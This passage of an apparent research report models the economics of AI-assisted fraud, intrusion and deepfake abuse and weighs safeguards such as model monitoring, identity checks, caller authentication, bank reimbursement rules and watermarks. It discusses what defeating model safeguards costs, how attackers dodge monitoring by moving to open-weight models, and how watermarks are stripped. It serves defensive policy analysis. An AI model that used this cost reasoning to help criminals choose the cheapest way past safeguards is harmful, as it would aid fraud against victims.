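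The table shows how much a threefold markup on AI would matter for three jobs: two weeks of messages on the fake dating apps, a 109-second scam call, and the takeover of Zero Energy. The markup does not apply to the phone line. The human labor costs for Zero Energy are based on an assumed one day to four weeks of work at $50,000 a year.

| Job | AI at official prices | AI at three times the price | People |
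|---|---|---|---|
| Dating-app messages (cheap model) | $2,400 | $7,200 | $28,000 to $187,000 |
| Scam call | $0.10 | $0.24 | $0.11 to $0.61 |
| Network takeover | $168 | $504 | $200 to $4,000 |

The cheap model would still cost much less than the lowest-paid typists, so it would save money on long text conversations even if its exact price is uncertain. For phone calls, a threefold markup would make AI cost more than callers who earn $1.41 an hour but less than those who earn $5. For the network takeover, AI would cost more than a person who could do the job in a day but less than one who needed a week.

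## Which capability saves attackers most once their other costs are counted?

AI agents probably save attackers the most money per successful attack. Long text conversations may cut costs by as large a percentage, and image generators probably enable the most new offenders. The percentage saved is smaller for a whole operation than for a single task, because attackers also pay for accounts, phone numbers, contact lists, web hosting, and people to receive and launder the money, none of which AI content supplies.

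### What criminals buy from each other

Few online criminals do every part of the job themselves. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) reviews research on the market where these criminals trade with each other. It divides the market into profit centres, which bring in money from victims, and support centres, which sell services to other criminals.

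One of their examples is a spammer who advertises fake designer handbags on Twitter. He buys his accounts from a merchant, who pays for internet addresses, workers to solve CAPTCHAs, and phone numbers to receive verification codes. Other suppliers host the shop, process the card payments and deliver the bags. AI could write his posts, but he would still earn nothing if the card payments failed.

Thomas and colleagues call payment a "unique bottleneck" because it connects the whole market. Banks that accepted high-risk merchants charged them 10% to 20% of each payment. Three banks handled payments for 95% of the web addresses advertised in spam, according to one study they cite.

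Some of these services are easier to buy than others. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) tracked eight anonymous online marketplaces between 2011 and 2017 and sorted about 44,000 listings by type. Services for turning crime into cash, or "cash-out", brought in $7.9 million, which was 93% of what sellers earned from products meant for criminal businesses. The figure overstates the trade in money laundering, because the best-selling cash-out products were stolen card details.

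They found no offers of "customer service", which includes dealing with the victims of extortion and fake technical support. Sellers in the phone category offered lines and numbers, but not people to persuade victims. These marketplaces suited quick, anonymous purchases, so criminals may have hired such people elsewhere. A language model now provides something close to this service at a fixed price per token.

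### Prices that have hardly changed

The table compares three things criminals buy. The older prices come from Thomas and colleagues. The recent price of an article assumes 700 tokens at GPT-6 Luna's output price.

| What the criminal buys | Price around 2015 | Recent price |
|---|---|---|
| English article of up to 500 words | $2 to $4 | $0.00035 |
| One phone verification for an account | $0.20 | $0.10 (UK) to $0.26 (US) |
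| A way to receive victims' money | 10% to 20% of the payment | 10% to 17% of the payment |

The article now costs several thousand times less, while the other two prices are about the same as before. The comparison is rough because the older payment fee was for processing cards and the recent one is for bank transfers through shell companies.

The recent verification prices come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which covers the year to July 2025. Prices vary widely by country and platform. They averaged $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. Worldwide, they averaged $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.08 for Meta. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one big provider's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a buyer pays $0.26 for every attempt,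 a working verification costs $1.24 from the first provider and at most $0.29 from the second.

A verified account alone doesn't make a convincing person, so scam compounds pay $70 to $100 for a profile with a purchased identity. Contact lists and hosting can be cheap. On the marketplaces van Wegberg and colleagues studied, the median listing cost about $7 for email lists and spam services, and $16 for hosting.

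#### Receiving the money

The best recent evidence on laundering fees comes from the leaked records of two scam call-centre operations. *Huge Ecosystem of Unregulated Payment Providers Helps Scammers Collect Victims' Money* (Stocks, Roonemaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a scammer in Georgia who needed to receive a British bank transfer of £7,000 from a victim. A payment provider supplied a bank account and a fake invoice within nine minutes. Such providers charged 10% to 17%. One that charged 13% earned at least $650,000 in about nine months, which implies that it handled at least $5 million.

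These services often break down. *Moving Bricks*, an interview study of launderers in Cambodia, describes a brokerage that gives scammers 30 minutes to get the victim to pay into a particular account. After that, the scammer has to place a new order and may receive different account details, which can make the victim suspicious. The launderers who hold the accounts also pay a deposit to a broker, and its size limits how much money they can handle at a time. Once they have received more than the deposit, they must pass money on before they can take more.

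Banks and police add to attackers' costs by freezing their accounts. *Cyber Scam Hubs and Human Trafficking* (Andriyanto, Fioroni and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese gang that sent small test payments to check that its accounts still worked, and replaced each batch after a few days.

Herley argued in 2010 that the supply of money mules limits theft from bank accounts. The leaked records suggest a looser limit on scams in which victims send the money themselves. The call centres could usually get an account within minutes by giving up part of the takings. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites a Chainalysis estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Laundering may therefore take a share of a gang's takings rather than cap them, at least for gangs with good contacts. If so, a gang that uses AI to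 find more victims can keep most of the extra money.

### Three operations

The share-of-cost formula shows how much cheaper a whole operation becomes when AI takes over one part of it. The table applies it to three operations, with a low and a high case for each. All amounts are per paying victim and combine reported prices with assumptions, so they are only illustrative.

| Operation | Work AI replaces | Laundering | Other costs | Total without AI | Total with AI | Saving |
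|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance scam, low | $600 (15%) | $2,550 | $850 | $4,000 | $3,440 | 14% |
| Romance scam, high | $2,000 (67%) | $500 | $500 | $3,000 | $1,040 | 65% |
| Phone scam, low | $500 (14%) | $990 | $2,010 | $3,500 | $3,100 | 11% |
| Phone scam, high | $1,500 (43%) | $580 | $1,420 | $3,500 | $2,100 | 40% |
| Intrusion, low | $10,000 (25%) | $17,000 | $13,000 | $40,000 | $31,680 | 21% |
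| Intrusion, high | $40,000 (67%) | $10,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $21,680 | 64% |

The laundering fee is 17% of the takings in the low cases and 10% in the high cases.

#### A long romance scam

*The Business of Exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025) reports wages of $300 to $700 a month for compound workers who are paid at all. If each chat worker finds one paying victim a month, that is $300 to $700 in wages per victim. Compounds also buy trafficked workers from each other, reportedly for $1,000 to $15,000 in Cambodia and up to $10,000 in Myanmar.

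The low case assumes a $300 wage, a purchase price of $1,000 spread over a year, and $217 a month for food, housing and guards. In the high case, these figures are $700, $10,000 and $467. A model that sends two messages a minute, 12 hours a day for 26 days, would cost about $40 at the rate estimated for the dating apps.

The victim loses $15,000 in the low case and $5,000 in the high case. Amerhauser and Thill put the average single transfer in a romance scam at $4,593 in 2023, and many victims make several. The other costs cover profiles, senior staff, rent and bribes. One trafficking victim alleged that his compound's manager paid the local police $30,000 a month. In a compound of 300 people, that would be $100 per person each month.

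AI might also lower some of these other costs. In 2024, an armed group in Myanmar charged a tax of about $248 on every worker in one scam district, which doesn't apply to AI models. Andriyanto and colleagues report that AI is already replacing human interaction "to some extent" and changing who scam compounds recruit.

Once a model does the chatting, the next bottleneck is probably the experienced staff who take the victim's money. A compound with ten times as many conversations would need more of these staff, as well as more profiles and bank accounts.

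#### A bulk phone scam

The call centres in the leaked records sold fake investments by phone. The Georgian centre took $35 million from 6,000 victims and had at least 85 staff, according to Qurium, a digital forensics group. That is about $5,800 per victim and, over roughly three years, about two victims per worker per month. The assumed cost of a worker, including bonuses, is $1,000 a month in the low case and $3,000 in the high case.

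A worker who spends half of each paid hour talking would talk for about 43 hours per victim. That much talking would cost about $100 at the AI price calculated earlier, excluding the phone line.

Finding victims costs more than that. Qurium (2025) found that a larger network of call centres paid outside marketers at least $11 million in one year. The network had 27,000 victims over four years, so marketing cost about $1,600 per victim. The low case uses that figure, and the high case uses $1,000. Financial Mirror reports a similar price of at least €1,000 for one victim's details. The remaining $410 to $420 covers phone lines, the office and managers.

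The next bottleneck is therefore the number of people interested in investing. About one in 14 people who register for more information becomes a victim, according to Qurium's *The Hunt*. If the centre pays for each registration and AI callers persuade only one in 28, the marketing cost per victim doubles to $3,200. The scam then costs $4,700 per victim in the low case, far more than with human callers. If AI callers persuade one in seven, the cost falls to $2,300. Persuasiveness matters more here than the callers' wages, and the experiments did not test whether AI callers could talk someone into investing their savings.

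#### A network intrusion with extortion

In this example, attackers break into ten companies and one pays a ransom of $100,000. A person paid $50,000 a year takes one week per intrusion in the low case and four weeks in the high case. An agent does the same work for $168, the median cost of taking over the Zero Energy test network. The other costs, assumed to be $1,000 to $1,300 per company, include initial access to the network, servers and the negotiation. The example uses the call centres' laundering fees, but ransomware gangs may pay different rates.

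These figures assume that the agent succeeds as often as a person. If it succeeds half as often, the attackers need 20 attempts and twice as many footholds for each ransom. The total in the low case then rises to about $46,000, so the agent costs more than the person it replaces. In the high case, it still saves 44%. The agents' near-perfect record on Zero Energy doesn't show whether they would succeed as often as people on a defended network, because no security team was defending that one.

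If agents do match people, the next bottleneck is finding companies that attackers can break into and that will pay. Agents can help with the search, but they can't make a company with good backups pay to recover its files.

### The five modalities compared

This table combines these results with prices from earlier sections. A blank cell means that no sound figure exists.

| Modality | Main labour replaced | Baseline cost | AI cost | Likely effect on the whole operation | Strength of evidence |
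|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Typists who talk to victims | $28,000 to $187,000 for 2.36 million messages | $2,400 | Romance scam 14% to 65% cheaper | Good for model prices, weak for compounds' costs |
| Voice | Paid callers | $0.33 for a 109-second call | $0.10 | Phone scam 11% to 40% cheaper | Good for prices, weak for long-term persuasion |
| Images | Finding or editing photos | $0.42 for a set of profile pictures | $0.17 | Small in fraud; in sexual abuse, the image itself does the harm | Good for prices, weak for effects |
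| Video: one performer with many faces | Extra performers | $11.54 a call | $2.69 to $6.15 | | Weak: asking prices |
| Video: imitating someone the victim knows | Actors who may not exist | | $1,000 to $10,000 for live software | May make some frauds possible | A few cases, no count of failures |
| Agents | Skilled hackers | $1,000 to $4,000 an intrusion | $168 | Intrusion 21% to 64% cheaper | Strong for one test network, weak for real victims |

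Text saves the largest percentage on the single task, 91% to 99%. Agents save 83% to 96%, and voice saves about 71% when the caller earns $5 an hour. For whole operations, the ranges for text and agents overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from these figures which saves more. Voice saves somewhat less because so much of the phone scam's cost is finding people to call.

Agents save attackers the most money, at $8,300 to $38,300 per paying victim, compared with $560 to $1,960 for text and $400 to $1,400 for voice. The lowest figure for agents is more than four times the highest for text. Part of the reason is that extorting a company is a much larger operation than courting one person.

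The number of new attackers depends less on these savings than on what kept people out before. Anyone with enough free time could already run a small romance scam, so AI mainly helps newcomers who don't speak the victim's language. It also lets existing gangs expand. Breaking into a network takes skills that most people lack, so agents could bring in many more newcomers.

By 2017, the main parts of a ransomware business seemed to be on sale, but Van Wegberg and colleagues saw no surge in purchases by people assembling one. They concluded that some critical parts were still hard to outsource. An agent can now supply much of the technical skill, but a newcomer still has to find a money launderer who won't steal the ransom.

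Image generation probably creates the most new offenders because making a fake nude of a classmate requires no bank account, money launderer or technical skill. Nobody has counted how many people who make such images would not have offended without AI, so this ranking is a judgment.

### Why the modalities increase each other's value

A scam often depends on several steps succeeding, so an improvement in one modality can make another more valuable. Suppose a scam compound can hold 100 conversations a month and 2% of them end in a payment, so two victims pay. AI text lets it hold 300 conversations, and a convincing video call raises the share who pay to 4%.

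| What the compound uses | Conversations | Share who pay | Paying victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| AI text | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| Video calls | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| Both | 300 | 4% | 12 |

Text adds four victims a month on its own and video adds two, but together they add ten. Video calls therefore add six victims a month at a compound that already uses AI text, because three times as many people reach the point where a call could convince them. At $5,000 per victim, the extra monthly income from the calls rises from $10,000 to $30,000. That would help explain why compounds advertise for performers and why the dating-app studio paid people for video calls after it had automated most of the texting.

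Two modalities can also do the same job. If an employee already believes a phone call in an executive's cloned voice, a fake video of that executive adds little.

The gain from combining modalities also depends on the rest of the operation. If the compound's launderers can handle only eight payments a month, AI text and video together bring in eight paying victims instead of 12, and the compound would gain more from another launderer than from a better model.

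## Which safeguards raise attackers' costs, and by how much?

A safeguard on one AI model can raise an attacker's cost per success only to that of the next-best tool. If each success costs $100 with one company's model and $130 with a rival's, the first company can add at most $30, because the attacker will switch at any higher price. Safeguards outside the model, such as bank checks, apply whichever AI tool the attacker uses.

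### Monitoring and the open-weight alternative

Musser worked out what this limit means for propaganda. In his model, the company running a language model detects some fraction of a propagandist's drafts and bans the account each time. The propagandist then spends half an hour to two hours getting a new account, which costs $6.84 in wages on average.

The table uses Musser's average costs and the review speed from the earlier example, so each draft costs about 8 cents. It assumes 75% of the company's drafts are usable and an open-weight model is 90% as good.

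| Who writes the posts | Cost per usable post | Cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| People | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| Open-weight model | $0.123 | $1.23 million |
| Company's model, before monitoring | $0.111 | $1.11 million |

If human writers were the only alternative to the company's model, monitoring could add almost $3.3 million to the propagandist's costs before he stopped using the model, which would require detecting about 3.6% of drafts. With the open-weight model available, he switches once monitoring has added about $120,000, which requires detecting only 0.14% of drafts. Improving detection beyond that rate costs the company money without raising the propagandist's costs further.

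Musser's own simulation gives similar results. Monitoring can raise an attacker's costs by up to about $3.5 million when there is no open-weight model, but by less than $250,000 when there is one that performs 90% as well as the monitored model.

Monitoring is still useful because propagandists don't always pick the cheapest method. Musser notes that networks of Twitter accounts have posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which suggests that their operators were using a monitored model. Small campaigns also have less reason to switch to an open-weight model. If the monitored model's provider detects one draft in 1,000, spending $600 to adapt an equally good open-weight model pays off only after about 130,000 posts. Monitoring therefore burdens small or unskilled operators more than large ones.

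### What a delay is worth

Open-weight models still lag behind the best closed ones at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap for an earlier version, GLM-5.2, at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the figures don't show whether the gap has grown since July.

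Open-weight models are often cheaper than closed ones for the jobs they can do. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. Blocking an attacker from Opus therefore adds nothing to his costs on such tasks. On harder tasks, a blocked attacker has to hire a skilled person or wait for open-weight models to improve.

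Delaying attackers' access to a new capability is useful if defenders use the time to repair their systems. Suppose a new model can exploit a type of flaw found in many companies' systems, and attackers get access to it after six and a half months. If companies repair 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, only about half are still vulnerable by then, so attackers can do about half as much damage. If companies repair only 2% a month, 88% are still vulnerable and the delay prevents little of the damage.

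The delay doesn't affect attackers who already have access to a closed model through a stolen key or an illegal reseller. It is also temporary. If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model could take over a network like Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027. But AISI cautions that the past gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

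Open-weight models already make slow security updates dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before the updates reached users. Developers can counter this by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, whatever model the attacker uses.

Companies can also extend the delay by restricting a new model to approved users. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in August. By October, Epoch AI was ranking it as an open-weight model. Restricting access also disadvantages some honest users, because a small hospital or a volunteer programmer is less likely to be approved than a large security company.

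### Why the limit differs between modalities

The next table uses prices from earlier sections. Its last column shows how much costs would rise if attackers had no AI tool and had to pay people instead.

| Job | Cost with AI | Next-best tool if one company blocks the attacker | Rise in cost without any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.36 million chat messages | $2,400 | Open-weight text model | $25,600 to $184,600 |
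| Five profile pictures | $0.17 | Open-weight image generator | $0.25 |
| 109-second scam call | $0.10 | Another speech service or an open-weight model | $0.23 (caller paid $5 an hour) |
| Network takeover | $168 | Older open-weight agent, if it can do the job | $832 to $3,832 (hacker paid $50,000 a year) |

Text has by far the largest figure in the last column, but no single company can impose that cost on attackers, because they can switch to open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, these were four months behind closed models in general ability in May 2026, and a romance scammer doesn't need the latest model. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. Image generators have the same problem, since people have been able to run good ones on their own computers for years.

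How much voice safeguards can raise an attacker's costs depends on what the voice is used for. A human caller can replace a stock AI voice for 23 cents, so even a complete ban on AI callers would add little to the cost of a call. A human can't easily replace a clone of a particular executive's voice, but an attacker blocked from one cloning tool can look for another.

A company's safeguards matter most for frontier agents, because for several months there may be no open-weight model that can do the same work. During that time, safeguards can raise an attacker's costs towards the cost of hiring a skilled human.

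The closed model with the weakest safeguards also limits how much the others' safeguards can raise attackers' costs, because an attacker who can manage with that model has no reason to pay to defeat a better-protected one. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found that defeating safeguards against help with weapons and cyberattacks cost about $58 for one leading model and $278 for another, while two others did not fail in testing. The difference in cost between the least and most resistant models was more than a hundredfold.

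Safeguards on open-weight models add almost nothing to attackers' costs. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in one evaluation. Even when a developer trains such a model to refuse, users can often undo the training.

### What AI companies can do

The main measures available to AI companies affect different attackers:

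| Measure | Attackers it burdens most | Attackers it hardly affects | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Those who need many accounts | Those with stolen accounts or good forgeries | Loss of privacy; exclusion of people without documents |
| Account bans | Those whose misuse is easy to recognise | Those whose requests look innocent | Wrongful bans |
| Usage limits | Bulk scammers and propagandists | Those with a single target | Extra cost for busy legitimate services |
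| Consent for voice cloning | Those who clone strangers cheaply | Those who use stock voices | Exclusion of people who can no longer speak |
| Shared intelligence | Those who move between companies | Those who run open-weight models | One mistake can follow a person everywhere |

**Identity checks and bans** work best together. In Musser's model, a ban every 1,000 drafts adds less than a cent to the cost of each draft, because a new account costs only $6.84. If identity checks raise the price of an account to $150, as in the earlier example of forged documents, the same rate of bans adds 15 cents a draft. A propagandist would switch to an open-weight model long before paying that, but an intruder who needs the newest agent may have to pay. If bans stop half of the intruder's attempts at a network takeover, each success requires, on average, two runs at $168 each and one replacement account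 at $150, or about $490 in total. That is almost three times the original $168, but about half the cost of a week's work by a hacker earning $50,000 a year.

**Usage limits** matter only for attacks that depend on volume. The fake dating apps sent about 169,000 messages a day. If each account had been limited to 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed 169 accounts. At a hypothetical $20 each, they would have cost $3,380, more than the studio's bill for two weeks of the cheap model. Someone faking a single phone call from an executive would never reach the limit.

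**Consent checks** can be as weak as a box to tick or as strict as asking the speaker to read a random sentence aloud. Suppose a strict check forces fraudsters to buy clones elsewhere for $100. They would stop using clones in random calls to grandparents, which cost 33 cents each without a clone. But a fraudster who spends $500 on each attempt to impersonate an executive, and succeeds 10% of the time, would still buy the clone if it raised his chance of success above 12%. A strict check would also shut out someone who has lost their voice to illness and wants to recreate it from old recordings.

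**Shared intelligence** lets one company block an attacker whom another has caught. This leaves the attacker fewer alternatives, but it also spreads mistakes. If a company has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are abusers, a detector that catches 90% of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 abusers and about 10,000 innocent people. If other companies copied the list without checking it, the innocent people could lose access to most closed models at once.

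### Making scam calls harder to place

US phone companies use STIR/SHAKEN to authenticate calls. The company where a call starts digitally signs it and grades it from A to C, based on how well the company knows the customer and whether the customer may use the calling number. The company that receives the call checks the signature and can use the grade to decide whether to block or label the call.

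Companies that earn money by carrying calls assign the grades. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telecoms regulator, cites an analysis in which the ten companies that originated the most robocalls gave the top grade to 89.4% of the calls they originated. A scammer who rents a real number from a careless phone company therefore pays almost nothing extra.

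Coverage is also uneven. TNS (2026), which sells call-protection services, found that the seven largest US phone companies sign about 85% of the calls they exchange with other companies, while smaller companies sign around 20%.

But the careless companies seem to be few. In another analysis cited by the FCC, 25 of the nearly 11,000 companies in the agency's database carried 80% of the illegal calls. The FCC has proposed that phone companies vet the companies whose calls they accept and act on signs of abuse. If these rules took effect, scammers would have to find new companies to carry their calls, whether their callers are human or AI. Honest phone companies would have to collect and check a lot of paperwork, which would be harder for small ones.

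The UK has focused on calls from abroad that display false British numbers. In a survey by Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, 26% of people said they would probably answer a call from an unfamiliar UK mobile number, compared with 9% for an unfamiliar international one. If people behave as they say, a foreign scammer who can no longer display a UK number would have to call 2.9 times as many people for each answer. At $5 an hour and 30 seconds per attempt, the cost of a human caller would rise from 16 to 46 cents per answered call. Waiting costs less with an AI caller, but it too would use up its contact list 2.9 times as fast.

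In July 2026, Ofcom published guidance on calls from abroad that appear to come from UK mobiles. The number will appear as withheld when a phone company can't verify it, according to ISPreview, though scammers can still use British SIM cards abroad. Friends may not answer calls from honest travellers whose numbers are withheld. MLex's *Mobile phone providers face new UK rules for cracking down on scammers* (2026) reports that another rule requires volume limits on pay-as-you-go SIM cards. These limits hinder bulk scam texting but not a call to one finance director.

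There is little evidence of how much caller ID rules reduce fraud. BT blocked up to a million calls a day within a month of adopting earlier measures, according to Ofcom, but scammers may have got through in other ways. Parallel Parliament's *Telephone Services* shows that the British government has not specifically assessed whether enforcing the rules reduced scam calls. In the US, complaints about illegal robocalls fell steadily from 2017 to 2024, then rose in 2025. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, credits its enforcement for keeping complaints well below their peak, but many people may have stopped answering or complaining.

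### Making banks pay

The best measured effect comes from a British rule on authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a scammer tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to repay eligible victims up to £85,000, with the cost split equally between the firm that sent the money and the firm that received it. This gives both firms a reason to stop the payment and the receiving firm a reason to close mule accounts, though it takes nothing directly from the scammer.

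Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found that the value of scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. If scammers' total effort stayed the same, each pound they stole took about 27% more effort. That increase applies whether they used text, voice or video, and whether the model was open or closed.

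The rule took effect for the whole market at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison. The best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their transactions reduced that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates reduced theirs by at most 23%. Some of this difference would probably have appeared anyway, because firms with an unusually bad year often have a more normal one next. But fraud might have grown without the rule, in which case the true effect is larger than 21%.

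Figures from the trade association UK Finance show APP losses rising 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million (Payment Expert, 2026). This appears to be the opposite result, but UK Finance counts a scam when a firm closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the payment happens. Victims of investment fraud can take 18 months to report it, so many claims from 2025 concern scams that predate the rule. When Frontier Economics counted claims by date and left out investment scams, the two sets of figures broadly agreed. The rule's effect on investment scams is therefore still unknown, and these scams include many of the long conversations that AI makes cheaper.

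#### Did the fraud go elsewhere?

The rule doesn't cover international payments or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Losses from international APP scams on personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that entire increase, the net fall in fraud was £34 million a year. Payment firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so in that case the rule cost more than it saved. Frontier Economics puts the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million, without subtracting any displaced fraud. The actual net benefit is probably between these two results, because some of the international increase would have happened without the rule.

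Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began before the rule. The rule has little effect on scammers who already ask for cryptocurrency, as many romance scammers do.

The burden on honest customers has been modest so far. Some payments, mainly those that look risky, take longer or require more checks, and firms may pass on their costs. The evaluation found no sign of the carelessness that critics had predicted once people expected repayment. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule. In its first 18 months, firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, according to the PSR (2026).

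#### Payment delays and name checks

Payment firms are also making more use of payment holds, which give the victim time to think or ask someone. In the Arup fraud, a hold on the first of the 15 transfers might have led the employee to contact headquarters before making the rest.

Holds also disrupt laundering. The brokerage in Cambodia that gives scammers 30 minutes to get a payment into a particular account could not work that way if the bank held the payment for a day. Launderers would have to keep accounts open longer, which would give banks more time to find the accounts. But a hold doesn't help if the scammer has coached the victim to expect one. It may also make an honest customer miss a deadline for a house purchase or an urgent bill.

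Britain's Confirmation of Payee service verifies accounts by telling customers whether the name they typed matches the name on the account. This makes it harder for a scammer to pose as a known company while using a money mule's personal account. The check doesn't help when the victim pays into an account in their own name at a cryptocurrency exchange, or when the scammer has registered a shell company with a plausible name. Customers making legitimate payments sometimes get a warning because they typed a nickname or a company's trading name.

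### Removing intimate images

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. Removal can limit how many people see the image, but it hardly changes the cost of making one.

Removing an image sooner can greatly reduce how many people see it. Suppose 1,000 people see an image on the first day and the number halves each day after that. About 2,000 people would see it in total, 1,500 of them in the first 48 hours. Removal at the 48-hour deadline would prevent only a quarter of the views, while removal after one day would prevent half. These figures assume that nobody uploads the image again.

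The law puts the most pressure on people who post images on large public platforms. It does little about a classmate who passes an image around in a private chat, or a blackmailer who only threatens to publish it. False takedown requests could also lead platforms to remove lawful images, especially if they have too little time to check.

### Watermarks, provenance records and labels

A watermark is a hidden pattern in AI output that software can detect. A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file that records how it was made or edited. A label tells the audience that content is artificial. The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect, and those who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed hidden disclosures and offer a free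 detection tool.

Watermarking and provenance rules mostly burden people who obey them and careless attackers who use ordinary commercial tools. A platform can use watermarks to find thousands of fake profile pictures if their creator left the marks in place. A more careful attacker can use an open-weight generator that adds no watermark. Removing a provenance record can be as easy as taking a screenshot. If that takes a minute, it costs about 8 cents at $5 an hour, which is negligible for someone attempting a $500,000 fraud.

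Watermarks and provenance records also help only if somebody checks them. An employee on a video call has no file with a provenance record to check, and a phishing email is usually too short to carry a reliable watermark.

Musser considered whether watermarks could work for open-weight text models. Existing methods added the mark on top of a finished model, so users could easily remove it. Researchers were exploring "deep" watermarks that would survive further training. If these became reliable, they could help detect text from propagandists who switch from a monitored model to an open one, where account bans cannot reach them. But developers of open-weight models would have to agree to include the watermarks, and older models without them would remain available.

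Provenance records may be more useful for proving that something is real than for exposing fakes. A news agency that signs its footage can point to the signature when a politician dismisses the footage as AI-generated, and forging that signature is much harder than removing one. But most genuine photos and videos have no provenance record. If viewers learn to distrust anything without one, this will hurt witnesses whose phones are too old to create the records and people who remove them because they could reveal who they are.

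## Should safeguards follow cost or realism?

A more convincing fake may not always help the attacker, because some scammers may earn more from a story that almost nobody believes. This weakens the case for basing safeguard spending on realism, which would put most of the money into stopping the fakes that people find hardest to recognise.

### Why some scammers tell implausible stories

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, looked at an online catalogue of emails that promise a share of a hidden fortune. Of these, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% some other West African country. By then the trick was so notorious that Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed "Nigeria". A scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would have named almost any other country.

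Herley's explanation is that scammers want replies only from people who are likely to pay. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a correspondence that takes up the scammer's time. If someone writes back for two weeks and then becomes suspicious, the scammer has spent that time and made no money. An absurd story puts such people off at the start, so most of those who do reply are gullible enough to pay.

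The table shows how this could work for an email sent to a million people. All the figures are invented, including the $1,000 that each victim pays.

| Opening email | Replies | Victims who pay | Profit if each reply costs $50 to handle | Profit if each reply costs $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible | 100 | 10 | $5,000 | $9,950 |
| Plausible | 2,000 | 20 | −$80,000 | $19,000 |

When people handle the replies, the plausible email yields twice as many victims as the implausible one but loses money. When a language model handles them for 50 cents each, the plausible email earns almost twice as much as the implausible one. In this example, the plausible email is more profitable only when handling a reply costs less than about $5.26.

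Herley has little direct evidence that scammers think this way. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that he had no data on which emails succeed. The Nigerian story may be the best that inexperienced scammers can manage, while a few others earn more with more realistic stories. Herley's arithmetic applies to any scam in which replies are expensive to handle, but nobody has shown how many real scams fit it.

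### How well do people recognise fakes?

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, which is the source of the 55.5% overall detection rate mentioned earlier. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, breaks the rate down by modality: 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text.

The review doesn't establish which modality is hardest to recognise, because the uncertainty in these rates is far larger than the differences between them. The rates would rank text first for realism and audio last, but the 95% interval runs from 37% to 66% for text and from 38% to 83% for audio.

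A newer review, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covers only still pictures of faces. Across 36 studies with 13,197 participants, people distinguished real faces from deepfakes with 56.1% accuracy. This is better than guessing, but not by enough to help someone much when checking a stranger's profile. In experiments that tried to improve people's performance, accuracy rose to 62.2%.

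Realism also varies a lot within one modality. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed student volunteers five-second silent clips of people speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The students recognised 52.6% of the clips from seven recent video generators as fake. They did better than Shykula and colleagues suggest in calling this barely above chance. The students labelled only 24% of the real videos as fake, and someone labelling videos as fake at random at that rate would have caught only 24% of the fakes.

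The students' detection rate was highest for Grok Imagine 1.0, a commercial generator, at 76.5%. It was lowest, at 25.2%, for LTX 2.3, an open-weight model, when that model worked from the first frame of a real video. The students called those LTX clips fake about as often as they did real footage. LTX 2.3 was also the fastest of the three open-weight generators, taking about three minutes per clip on one high-end chip. Wan 2.2 took 33 minutes, and the students recognised its clips as fake more often.

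Newer generators aren't always more convincing either. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how well 524 people could recognise AI-generated faces from five generators released between 2020 and 2025. Accuracy depended strongly on the generator, but faces from newer, more advanced ones were not necessarily harder to recognise.

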